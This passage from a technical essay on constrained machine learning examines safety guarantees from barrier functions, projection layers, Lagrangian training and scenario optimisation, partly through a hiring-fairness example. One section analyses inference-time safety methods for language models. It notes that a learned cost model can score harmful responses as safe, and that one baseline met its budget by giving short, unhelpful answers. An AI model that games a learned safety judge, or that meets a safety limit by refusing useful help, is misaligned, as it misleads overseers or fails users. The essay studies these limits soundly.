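The correction's starting point matters most in *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026), which plans vehicle paths under 200 nonlinear constraints on collisions, curvature and waypoint spacing. *DiffSlack* turns each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 into an equation g(y) + s² = 0. Since s² cannot be negative, any solution of the equation satisfies the inequality. The network predicts s as well as y, which gives the correction a better starting point. But the correction converges only locally, so the raw prediction must lie close enough to the permitted set. The paper gives a lower bound on the probability of this, which rises as the average squared distance from the set falls. That average is over inputs and depends on how well training went, so for difficult nonlinear problems a "hard" layer may still have some violation rate α that has to be measured.

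### Filtering the actions of a machine

A robot's controller can choose an action that is harmless at first but makes a collision unavoidable a second later. A constraint on actions therefore needs a model of how the system moves. One approach is a shield, which checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones with actions from a backup policy. The check relies on reachability analysis, which calculates the states the system could reach.

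A control barrier function achieves something similar with a formula. It is a function h of the state x that is positive or zero only in safe states. Suppose the system moves according to ẋ = F(x) + G(x)u, where u is the action and engineers know F and G. The controller may choose only actions for which

∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −κh(x),

with a fixed κ > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from danger h is large and may fall quickly, but at the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. For a given state this is a linear constraint on u, and the projection formula applies to it directly.

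Suppose a cart is h metres from a wall and drives towards it at u metres per second, and κ is 0.5 per second. The condition becomes u ≤ 0.5h. The cart may travel at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second at 2 metres, and it never reaches the wall.

Suppose the floor slopes, adding 0.3 metres per second to the cart's speed towards the wall, and the model omits this. A cart that always takes the highest permitted speed hits the wall after about six seconds, even though every action satisfied the condition. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a level floor.

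Min and Azizan compared a conventional filter with a trained one on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. The conventional filter starts with a controller designed without regard to the obstacles and changes each action to the nearest one that satisfies the barrier conditions. It caused no violations, but its average cost (a combination of the vehicle's state and control effort) was 948. A network trained with HardNet's layer also had no violations, and its cost was 519 because it could plan for the whole trajectory instead of staying close to the original controller. It took 2.7 milliseconds on the test set, while the conventional filter took 579. A network trained with a penalty for violations reached a cost of 480 but broke the barrier conditions. In a sample trajectory it still appeared to miss the obstacles, since the conditions are stricter than avoiding a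 collision.

### Searching only among solutions declared safe

A designer can also restrict the algorithm to parameters θ in a set S that someone has declared safe. One way is to project θ back into S after every training step. In the aptitude example, S contains the lines with |d| ≤ 0.1, which have slopes from 0.95 to 1.05. If training starts at slope 1, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the mean squared error lowers the slope to 0.8. The projection returns it to 0.95, where it stays after further steps. This is the best permitted line, which the Seldonian algorithm almost never returned even with 6,000 held-out applicants.

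The employer can't do this, because the interval from 0.95 to 1.05 comes from the population. In general,

d = θ₁ × (gap in mean résumé scores) − (gap in mean aptitudes),

where each gap is group A's mean minus group B's. Both gaps are 2 in the example. If the gap in résumé scores were 1.6 instead, the permitted slopes would run from about 1.19 to 1.31. An employer who kept to the old interval would then always return a line with |d| between 0.32 and 0.48, with no violation of the constraint as written. Estimating the gaps from the 1,000 applicants would bring back the sampling error that a hard constraint was supposed to avoid.

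Partial knowledge can be enough, however. Suppose the employer knows that résumé scores are right on average within each group, even though individual scores are noisy. Then the two gaps are equal, and d is (θ₁ − 1) times that gap, so a slope of 1 gives d = 0 in any such population. If mean aptitudes also lie between −3 and 3, the gap is at most 6, and every slope from 0.984 to 1.016 satisfies the limit. The employer could choose 0.984 without any data and be certain of satisfying the limit, though the mean squared error would be 0.97 instead of 0.9075. But the guarantee fails if résumé scores are not equally fair to both groups, and an employer worried about discrimination has good reason to doubt that they are.

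Thomas and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning algorithm, from a 2013 paper that Thomas co-wrote, which deploys only policies from a safe set. The user must supply this set, and the paper does not cover how to find it. Other researchers have proposed deriving constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, but Thomas and colleagues say this gives no practical guarantee that the constraints are right.

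A set that an expert has approved may also fail to guarantee the property the user wants. In the insulin experiment, the physician's ranges were such a predefined set, yet the ordinary algorithm often made low blood sugar more prevalent while staying within them.

### Can users know the safe set?

The objection to hard constraints in the 2017 preprint is that they require knowledge users don't have. In the preprint's example, a neural network controls a robot. A user who wants the robot never to harm a human can't remove the dangerous networks from the possible ones, because nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do.

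Projection layers avoid part of this difficulty. The engineer specifies the permitted outputs, and the layer makes every network comply, so nobody has to know which networks would be dangerous without it. The objection to listing safe values of θ therefore doesn't apply to constraints on outputs, provided that someone can specify which outputs are safe.

In physical and engineering problems, a and b often come from the manufacturer's specification or the process equations, which are better sources than a sample of past data. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives the limits of an actuator (such as a motor or valve) and portfolio weights as examples of permitted sets that stay the same for every input. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) includes a distillation process with nine outputs. Four of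 its constraints are linear in those outputs, so one formula enforces all four exactly.

Thomas and colleagues concede much of this, writing that constraints on the feasible set can be effective for some definitions of undesirable behaviour if the user has detailed knowledge of the problem. So the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about who the user is. The engineer with a model of the vehicle has that knowledge, but the businessperson fitting a line in Excel usually doesn't.

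Expertise would not help with every requirement, though, because a layer can enforce only what a program can calculate from the input and the output. It can't keep each applicant's prediction within two points of the truth, because the truth is unknown when the line makes the prediction. It also can't enforce |d| ≤ 0.1, because d is an average over people the employer has not met. "Do not harm a human" becomes a hard constraint only after someone has translated it into distances, speeds or forces, and no proof about the layer covers that translation.

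### "Almost surely safe" language models

Nobody has a formula for the safe set for text, but Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee that resembles a hard constraint in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. "Almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability one", though they also describe it as a probability approaching one. Their method, InferenceGuard, steers the language model's choice of words as it writes, without changing its weights.

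They treat text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A safety cost function gives each token a cost cₜ ≥ 0, and the whole response has a budget B. An ordinary constrained formulation would limit the expected total cost. With a budget of 10, that permits a model whose responses have a total cost of 0 half the time and 20, twice the budget, the other half.

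InferenceGuard instead adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = B and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ,

where γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With γ = 1 this is plain subtraction. If B is 10 and three tokens cost 3, 4 and 5, the remaining budget goes from 10 to 7, 3 and −2. Because costs are never negative, an overspent budget can't recover. Ji and colleagues then redefine the task cost, which measures how unhelpful the response is, as infinite once z is zero or below. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary minimisation.

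Their safety theorem states that if an optimal policy for the new problem exists and has finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely. A policy with any positive probability of using up the budget would incur an infinite cost with that probability, so its expected cost would also be infinite. The harder part of their analysis shows that an optimal policy exists and that the method can search for it using the model's internal states instead of the text.

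The finite-cost condition requires that at least one response to the prompt stays within the budget. A fixed refusal that the cost function scores at zero would satisfy it for every prompt, much as NSF does for a Seldonian algorithm. One comparison method in the experiments behaved somewhat like this, often staying within the budget by giving very short, unhelpful answers.

InferenceGuard's implementation differs from the optimal policy in the theorem because it replaces the infinite cost with a large number n, and a finite penalty allows trade-offs. With n = 1,000, a 0.4% risk of exceeding the budget adds an expected penalty of only 4 points, so a policy that takes this risk to lower the expected task cost by 5 points scores better than one that avoids it. The program also samples a limited number of continuations at a time and keeps the most promising, but the sample may contain no safe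 continuation. In one version, a small trained network called a critic predicts whether each continuation will stay within the budget, and its predictions can be wrong.

The experiments reflect this gap. Ji and colleagues set the budget at 10 and used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set for testing the safety of language models. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had such training. These were the highest rates among the methods compared, but the violation rate α was still about 9% on Alpaca-7B, the model with the greater need for protection. The 100% rate was measured on a sample of prompts. If that sample was all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.09%.

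The guarantee depends more on the safety cost itself, which in these experiments came from another trained language model. That model can assign a low cost to a harmful response. Such a response stays within the budget and so satisfies the theorem. It also counts as safe in the reported rates, because the evaluation used the same kind of learned cost. The 91% and 100% therefore measure how well the search keeps the learned cost within budget. Estimating how often the responses are harmful would require people, or another independent judge, to assess a fresh sample of them. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees hold for prompts written to trick the model, which would need separate study.

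## Constraints enforced on the training data

An output layer can't enforce the employer's limit of |d| ≤ 0.1, because the limit applies to a population average. But a training program can use the data on the 1,000 past applicants to calculate the sample value of d for any line, and keep adjusting the line until that value is within the limit.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Write ℓ̂(θ) for the loss on the training data and ĝ(θ) for the sample value of g(θ). Lagrangian training replaces the constrained problem with

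min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of ℓ̂(θ) + λ ĝ(θ).

If a model violates the sample constraint, ĝ(θ) is positive, so increasing λ raises the total without limit. If the model satisfies the constraint, the λ that maximises the total makes the second term zero and leaves only the loss. The model that minimises this maximum therefore has the lowest loss of all the models that satisfy the constraint on the sample.

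Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they have since revised, describe a simple way to look for it, which alternates two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η ĝ(θ)), then θ ← θ − η′ ∇[ℓ̂(θ) + λ ĝ(θ)].

Here η and η′ are step sizes. While the model violates the constraint, the multiplier λ rises in proportion to the violation, so the next model updates give more weight to reducing it. When the model satisfies the constraint by a margin, λ falls, though never below zero, and the updates give more weight to accuracy again. If η = 0, λ stays constant and the method becomes a fixed penalty, whose weight someone has to find by trial and error.

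In the aptitude example, least squares underrates group A, so the limit that matters is −d ≤ 0.1. With the population values, the line that minimises the total for a given λ has slope (2 + λ)/3. Suppose the program starts at λ = 0, uses η = 1 and refits the line completely after each change of λ.

| λ | Slope θ₁ | Gap −d | Excess over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| 0.567 | 0.856 | 0.289 | 0.189 |
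| 0.756 | 0.919 | 0.163 | 0.063 |
| 0.819 | 0.940 | 0.121 | 0.021 |
| 0.85 (final) | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 |

The final multiplier also gives the rate at which the mean squared error falls as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would lower the error by about 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085.

With a step size of 3, the multiplier would instead alternate between 0 and 1.7 forever, and the slope between 0.67 and 1.23.

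### Why training may not converge

The aptitude problem is convex, so the updates settle if the step size is small enough. Problems involving neural networks are not convex, and Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable example to show how the updates can then fail. The example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit on sin x. If the limit is 0.3, the solution is x ≈ 0.305. But for any fixed λ, cos x + λ sin x is lowest at one end of the interval. When λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the minimum jumps to 0, where sin x is well below the limit, so λ falls again and the plain alternating updates never settle.

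A proportional-integral controller, which is standard in control engineering, can damp these swings by making the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. With enough damping, the updates converged to the correct solution at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The theory guarantees convergence only when training starts near a solution. For large networks, the violation is also estimated from small random batches of examples, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that training can oscillate or diverge.

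Lagrangian training still often works in practice. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier had to assign class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 values of η spread over six orders of magnitude, 15 brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. With the five smallest values, the multiplier grew too slowly to get there in the time allowed. None of 20 fixed penalty weights from the same grid hit the target, although a finer grid might have contained one that did. Lagrangian training took about 5% longer per run than training with a fixed penalty.

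This is good evidence that the training program can reach a level the user specifies, but it is not evidence that the level will hold for new cases, and Ramirez and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Wrong half the time

Suppose training finds the line with the lowest sample error among all lines whose sample gap is at most 0.1. The least-squares line has a gap of about 0.67, so the limit binds, and the returned line's sample value of d is exactly −0.1.

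Let G_X be the gap between the two groups' sample means in résumé scores and G_Y the same gap in aptitudes. The returned slope then satisfies θ₁G_X − G_Y = −0.1, so

θ₁ = (G_Y − 0.1)/G_X.

The true gap is larger than 0.1 if this slope is below 0.95. Multiplying through by G_X, which is positive in any realistic sample, turns that condition into

0.95 G_X − G_Y > −0.1.

The left side is the sample value of d for the line with slope 0.95, which was fixed in advance. It is normally distributed around the true value of −0.1, so it exceeds −0.1 with probability one half.

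In half of all samples, the best permitted line looks fairer than it is. Training then flattens the line a little more, until it reaches the limit as measured on the sample, which puts it past the true limit.

The true d of the returned line has a standard deviation of about 0.06 around −0.1, so in one training set out of 20 the true gap is 0.2 or more, twice what the employer asked for. More data makes the violations smaller but does not reduce how often they happen. With 100,000 applicants the standard deviation would be 0.006, but the line would still break the limit about half the time, a confidence failure rate ten times the δ = 0.05 that the employer wanted.

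A line is also a favourable case, because its slope alone determines the gap. A network with many weights can reduce its sample gap by fitting peculiarities of the 1,000 applicants, so its true gap may exceed the limit much more than half the time.

### How far the violation can go

Learning theory offers a bound on the size of these violations. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend the classical theory of learning from samples to problems with constraints. They call a class of models "probably approximately correct constrained" (PACC) learnable if, for any tolerance ζ and any δ, enough data make it possible to find a model that with probability at least 1 − δ satisfies both

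- loss within ζ of the best permitted model's loss, and
- g(θ) ≤ ζ.

The Seldonian requirement uses 0 where this definition uses ζ. With ζ = 0.1, the employer's line would count as a success even if the true gap were 0.2.

The definition also covers requirements on each input. Inputs with total probability up to ζ may then break the requirement, so ζ limits the violation rate α. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) builds on the same definition for constraints of this kind. In one of Chamon and Ribeiro's experiments, a small network predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Reversing the recorded gender changed its prediction for about 8% of the people in the test set. Training with a constraint on each person reduced this to below 1%.

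Their first theorem shows that, if the losses are bounded, the exact solution of the sample-constrained problem meets the PACC definition given C(v + log(1/δ))/ζ² examples from each distribution. Here C is a constant and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in the class can label in every possible combination. Learning without constraints needs data at the same rate, so constraints make learning no harder in this statistical sense. But training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the exact solution.

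The second theorem therefore covers the solution of the Lagrangian problem, under stronger assumptions:

- Each loss is bounded, and as a function of the model's prediction it is convex and changes at a limited rate. The main loss is strongly convex.
- The networks have a finite VC dimension and can approximate every function in some larger convex class to within a fixed distance.
- Some network satisfies the constraints with room to spare, both in the population and on the sample.

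Squared error is convex in the prediction, but a count of mistakes, such as a false negative rate, is not. Under these assumptions the violation is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

ζ = B √( [1 + ln(4(n + 2)(2m)ᵛ/δ)] / m ),

for n constraints on averages, m examples and losses between 0 and B. The term shrinks as the data grow and increases with the complexity of the model. If the networks approximate the larger class imperfectly, the theorem allows an extra loss of accuracy that more data can't remove, but no extra violation.

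A third theorem covers an actual training procedure, assuming that after each change of the multipliers, the program retrains the network until the Lagrangian is close to its minimum. Chamon and Ribeiro note that the convergence guarantee no longer holds if the program alternates between updating the network and updating the multipliers, which takes much less computation and is what they did in their own experiments. Even where the guarantee holds, it bounds the value of the Lagrangian, and a value within that bound doesn't by itself show that the final network satisfies the constraints.

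### Tightening the limit

If the violation can't exceed ζ, one remedy is to make the training limit stricter by ζ, so that the program accepts a model only if ĝ(θ) ≤ −ζ. In principle this gives a full Seldonian guarantee.

The reason is in the proof of the first theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample value ĝ(θ) and the population value g(θ) differ by at most ζ for every model in the class at once. When that happens, any model with ĝ(θ) ≤ −ζ also has g(θ) ≤ 0, however the program found it, so neither convexity nor convergence is necessary. The program only has to check the sample value of the final model and return NSF if it exceeds −ζ. Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ then holds, and the program can train on all the data instead of holding some back.

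Making ζ small enough to be useful takes a very large training set. If scores and aptitudes again lie between −3 and 3, then B = 24, and v = 2 for a line. The employer's 500 pairs of applicants then give ζ ≈ 4.9, almost fifty times the limit on d. Reducing ζ to 0.1 would take about 4.3 million applicants, twenty times as many as the Hoeffding test needs on held-out data. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and a loss between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 would take about 9.5 billion examples. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, and large language models have many billions of weights.

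These numbers are high because the bound has to hold for every distribution and every model in the class. A margin designed for one problem can be far smaller. Since neighbouring lines have almost identical sampling errors, the employer needs roughly the margin for a single line, which is 0.031 with 10,000 applicants. Training to a sample gap of 0.069 would give a slope of about 0.966 and a mean squared error of about 0.935, and the line would break the true limit in 5% of training sets. The Seldonian algorithm with 6,000 held-out applicants returned a line only 66% of the time, with a slope of 0.98 and a higher error of 0.961. Tightening can therefore give better results than a held-out test, but only if someone has analysed the particular model to find a sharp margin. Here that analysis relies on approximately normal errors, so the result would be quasi-Seldonian.

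The definition given by Thomas and colleagues allows such an algorithm, since it doesn't prescribe a held-out test. The theory shows that constrained training can satisfy their requirement without one.

### When the losses are not convex

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, examine how much of the Lagrangian theory still holds when the losses are not convex, as with error rates and many fairness measures. The example with cos x and sin x shows the difficulty. At λ = 1, the total is equally low at x = 0 and x = π/2. Choosing π/2 for 30% of cases and 0 for the rest keeps the average of sin x at exactly 0.3. But a user who wants one solution must choose between 0, which is needlessly cautious, and π/2, which far exceeds the limit.

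In general, the best multipliers determine only an average of the constraint values over several near-optimal models. Some earlier methods therefore return a random mixture of models. Rahimi and colleagues measure how far a single model's constraint values can be from this average. If this distance is zero, Lagrangian training can come arbitrarily close to an optimal permitted model, given enough data and a further condition on how the trained models behave as the data grow. If the distance is greater than zero, a violation of up to that size can remain however much data there is.

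The amount of data needed depends on the unknown distribution. Rahimi and colleagues prove that, for the very rich model classes they study, no sample size works for all distributions, even without constraints. They add that earlier results also depend on the distribution, because those results rely on the assumption that some model satisfies the constraints by a margin, which rules out some distributions. A user can't compute δ from such a theorem before training.

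### Separate data for the multipliers

The VC dimension enters the bound because the same examples are used to train the weights and enforce the constraint. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) instead update the weights on a training set and the multipliers on an independent validation set. A model may have millions of weights, which can overfit the training set, but there are only about as many multipliers as constraints, so the multipliers have little room to overfit the validation set.

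To prove this, Cotter and colleagues restrict the multipliers to a finite grid and assume that training always returns the same model for the same multipliers. The training set then fixes a finite list of possible models before the program uses any validation data, and a version of Boole's inequality covers the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation value of each constraint differs from its population value by less than

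b √( [n ln(10B/τ) + ln(2n/δ)] / 2V ),

where V is the number of validation examples, b is the width of the constraint loss's range, B bounds all the losses and τ sets the precision of the optimisation. The complexity of the model doesn't appear. For one constraint on a loss between 0 and 1, with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 2,100 validation examples bring the margin down to 0.05. The bound based on VC dimension required 9.5 billion for the same margin.

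In theory, tightening the limit by this smaller amount could give a Seldonian guarantee for large networks too, but the guarantee is for a randomised classifier, which randomly picks one of the models saved during training for each prediction. The theorems also require either a near-perfect optimiser or strongly convex losses, and Cotter and colleagues say that the practical algorithms in their experiments have no guarantee.

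Separate validation data would not help the employer much unless the program also tightened the constraint. If the program adjusts the multiplier until the gap on 500 validation applicants is exactly 0.1, the earlier derivation applies with the validation means in place of G_X and G_Y. The true gap is still too large half the time, and its standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.085 because the validation set has fewer applicants.

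Cotter and colleagues tested the idea on four data sets. The "one set" version used all the training data to fit both the weights and the multipliers, and the "two sets" version split the same data in half, one half for each. The violations below are for the worst constraint on test data, averaged over 100 runs. A negative number means the classifier satisfied every constraint with some margin.

| Task | Violation, no constraints | Violation, one set | Violation, two sets | Error, one set | Error, two sets |
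|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

The problem was clearest on the reoffending task, where the network trained with one set satisfied its constraints on the training data by a margin of 0.005 but violated them on the test data by 0.038, almost as much as a network trained without constraints. Using two sets reduced that violation by about 90%. It made almost no difference for the business records, where the program failed to satisfy the constraints even on its own data. On the other three tasks, the error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

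Three of the four average violations are still positive with two sets. Cotter and colleagues report averages but not the share of runs that exceeded a limit, so the table gives little information about δ. Even the average of −0.008 could include many runs with a violation.

### One multiplier for a language model

The same kind of constraint applies to language models, as a limit on the average harmfulness of responses. Safe RLHF (2023) enforces this limit by fine-tuning the model with a Lagrange multiplier. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fit only the multiplier and leave the model's weights unchanged.

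Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r that scores how helpful a response is and a cost model c that scores how harmful it is. In the version with the best theoretical support, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc. To choose λ, the program samples responses to a small set of calibration prompts and minimises

q(λ) = β E[ ln E exp((r − λc)/β) ] + λε.

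The outer average is over prompts and the inner one over the model's responses, ε is the limit on expected cost, and β controls how far the chosen responses can depart from the model's usual ones. The slope of q at λ is ε minus the expected cost under the response distribution that λ determines. That expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the right multiplier. The problem is convex because it allows any distribution over responses, not just those that a network's weights can produce, so the oscillations of Lagrangian training don't occur.

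Chittepu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated multiplier is within a certain distance of the ideal one. This δ does not bound the probability that the expected cost exceeds the limit ε, because an estimate within that distance can still be too low, which puts the cost over the limit. If the ideal multiplier puts the expected cost exactly at ε and the errors are roughly symmetric, the cost exceeds ε about half the time, as with the employer's line.

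The distance in the theorem is also very loose. If rewards and costs are at most 1 in size, β is 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 2, getting just one of its terms down to 0.1 takes about 670 billion sampled responses per prompt. They mention but do not analyse a more promising idea, which is to tighten the constraint by recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values.

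In experiments with two models of about three billion parameters, the calibrated multiplier λ kept expected cost within the limit. With lower values, expected cost exceeded the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF was best overall.

These results come from learned reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods using public models instead of the ones that had guided the choice of responses, and the public models rated the responses chosen with λ = 0 as highly harmful. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of responses to the same prompts were less clear. When LARA picked among complete responses, GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings were nearly the same at λ = 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to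 the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models. A judge that merges the two qualities could fail to detect a trade-off between them. But GPT-4o-mini did rate responses as more harmless at higher λ when the program applied the multiplier token by token as the model wrote. The theory supports this use only as a heuristic.

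## Chance constraints

Lagrangian training can keep average harm within a limit while some individual cases go badly wrong. A user who cares about individual cases can limit the share of them that go wrong instead. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced this kind of requirement, the chance constraint, in 1959:

minimise f(θ) subject to Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

Here f is the function to minimise, and W represents what the user cannot control or predict, such as the next applicant. A positive g(θ, W) means the solution θ behaves unacceptably when W occurs, so the constraint keeps the probability of unacceptable behaviour at or below α. The original formulation requires the user to know the distribution of W.

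### What a known distribution allows

For some distributions, an ordinary formula can replace the probability. Take the constraint W·θ ≤ b, and let the coefficients W be jointly normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then W·θ is normal with mean μ·θ and variance θᵀΣθ, so the chance constraint holds exactly when

μ·θ + z √(θᵀΣθ) ≤ b,

where z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 for α = 0.05. For α up to one half, the solutions that satisfy this inequality form a convex set, and standard solvers can find the best one.

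The employer's prediction errors fit this pattern because θ₁X + θ₂ − Y is linear in the line's coefficients, and X and Y are jointly normal within each group. With a zero intercept, the errors in group B have mean 1 − θ₁ and standard deviation √((1 − θ₁)² + θ₁²). For a slope of 0.95, the left side of the formula is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.951, or 1.61, so the line overrates about 5% of group B by more than 1.61 points. An employer who wants at most 5% of group B overrated by more than two points can accept this line.

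### What estimation does to the limit

The employer has to estimate the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the line is fixed in advance and the employer measures the line's errors on 100 past applicants from group B. The obvious limit is the sample mean plus 1.645 sample standard deviations. In about 51% of samples, this limit is below the true 95th percentile and so covers fewer than 95% of future applicants. The employer's line on the edge of the sample constraint had the same problem.

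A larger factor fixes this. Published tables of tolerance factors give the multiplier needed to cover a given share of a normal population with a given confidence. For 95% coverage and 95% confidence, the factor is 1.927 with 100 observations and 1.727 with 1,000. With 100 applicants and the slope 0.95, the limit is 1.88 points on average, compared with 1.61 when the distribution is known. The factor 1.645 accounts only for α = 0.05, while 1.927 also accounts for δ = 0.05.

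Tolerance factors still assume a normal distribution. A user who doubts that assumption can use an ambiguous chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a specified set. If the set contains every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, the factor becomes √((1 − α)/α), or 4.36 for α = 0.05. The limit for the slope 0.95 then rises to 4.20 points, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. The user still has to supply the right mean and standard deviation, or a set wide enough to cover errors in their estimates.

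### Two probabilities in the 2017 argument

Thomas and colleagues explain their objection to chance constraints by returning to the robot controlled by a neural network θ. W is now the world that the robot will face tomorrow. A chance constraint defines a safe set of networks, those that would harm someone with probability at most α. A user who knew the distribution of W could in principle determine which networks belong to this set. Otherwise, the user has a hard constraint whose permitted set is unknown.

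A chance constraint limits the probability that a solution misbehaves to α, while a Seldonian constraint limits the probability that a learning algorithm returns a solution that misbehaves too often to δ. These are the same two levels as in the tumour example. The preprint uses δ in both formulas, which makes them look more alike than they are.

The distinction is sound, and the factors 1.645 and 1.927 show that it has practical consequences, but it doesn't imply that every chance-constrained method leaves the second probability uncontrolled. In the preprint, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge methods that need only samples of W, but object that the variants tend to assume a convex problem and a restricted class of distributions, such as normal ones. They conclude that, to the best of their knowledge, no variant can handle the aptitude example.

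### Samples in place of a distribution

One of the methods they cite is the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the mid-2000s. The user collects N independent samples of W, called scenarios, from a simulator or from records of past cases, and solves

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ, Wᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Let V(θ) be the violation rate of a solution on new cases, and let θ_N be the solution to the sampled problem. In 2008 Campi and Simone Garatti proved that for a convex problem with k decision variables,

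Pr(V(θ_N) > α) ≤ Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

The probability on the left is over the N scenarios. The sum on the right equals the chance of getting fewer than k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) also assumes that every sampled problem has a solution and that the problem is non-degenerate, which excludes certain coincidences among the constraints.

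The theorem holds for any distribution of W. If the user chooses N so that the right side is at most δ, then Pr(V(θ_N) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. This is the Seldonian requirement with V(θ) − α as the behavioural constraint, the same form that UMass Amherst's tutorial uses for a limit on the failure rate. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) uses the name "double-level-of-probability approach" and distinguishes the randomness of the samples from that of the new case. So for convex problems and limits on a violation rate, a chance-constrained method controlled both probabilities nine years before the preprint.

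The reason lies in the support scenarios, which are those whose removal would change the solution. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that a convex problem with k decision variables has at most k of them. Suppose one of N + 1 scenarios is set aside at random and the problem is solved with the rest. If the solution violates the constraint for the missing scenario, restoring that scenario would change the solution, so it must be a support scenario of the full set. The chance of this is at most k/(N + 1), which bounds the average violation rate. Campi and Garatti's formula goes further and bounds the chance that the rate exceeds α.

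For α = δ = 0.05, a problem with one variable needs 59 scenarios, one with two variables needs 93, and one with ten needs 311. According to *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019), the bound is exact when the number of support scenarios always equals its maximum, and conservative otherwise. A simpler sufficient rule is

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/δ) + k).

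This formula requires 200 scenarios for two variables, compared with 93 under the exact formula. For a model with a billion parameters, it requires about 40 billion, and the exact formula still requires about 20 billion. The sample size needed for a test on held-out data does not depend on the number of variables, k, because the test evaluates a single finished model.

### The employer's line as a scenario problem

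Suppose the employer wants to fit a line with the narrowest band around it that contains all 1,000 past applicants. The employer minimises the band's half-width h subject to |θ₁xᵢ + θ₂ − yᵢ| ≤ h for every applicant, with three variables: the slope θ₁, the intercept θ₂ and h. The resulting band extends about 2.4 points either side of the line. By the theorem, with 95% confidence over the training data, at most 0.63% of new applicants will fall outside it. The employer gets this guarantee without holding out any applicants or assuming normal errors.

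This works well for an employer worried about large individual errors. It doesn't help with fairness between the groups, because the narrowest bands occur at slopes of around 0.63, where the gap in mean errors is even larger than with least squares.

The limit |d| ≤ 0.1 is harder to express this way because d is an average, so no single applicant can satisfy or break it. But a scenario can be a whole batch of applicants. Suppose the employer with 10,000 records uses 4,000 to measure accuracy and splits the other 6,000 into five batches of 1,200, with the groups equally represented in each. The program then searches for the most accurate line whose sample value of d lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in all five batches.

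In any batch, the sample value of d is as likely to be above the true value as below it. A line whose true |d| exceeds the limit of 0.1 therefore fails in more than half of all possible batches. Since d depends only on the slope, k = 1, and the theorem with α = 1/2 bounds the chance of returning such a line by (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

For about 90% of data sets, some slope satisfies all five batches, and the program returns a slope of around 0.98. For the rest, it returns No Solution Found. With the same 6,000 applicants held out, the Seldonian test passed a line with slope 0.98 only 66% of the time.

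So the claim that no variant can handle the example is mathematically wrong. The construction needs errors in d that are symmetric around the true value. This holds exactly here, but in most problems it holds only approximately, for large batches, so the method would be quasi-Seldonian there. The usability claim is more plausible, because the businessperson fitting a line in Excel is unlikely to think of turning batches into scenarios.

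### Problems that are not convex

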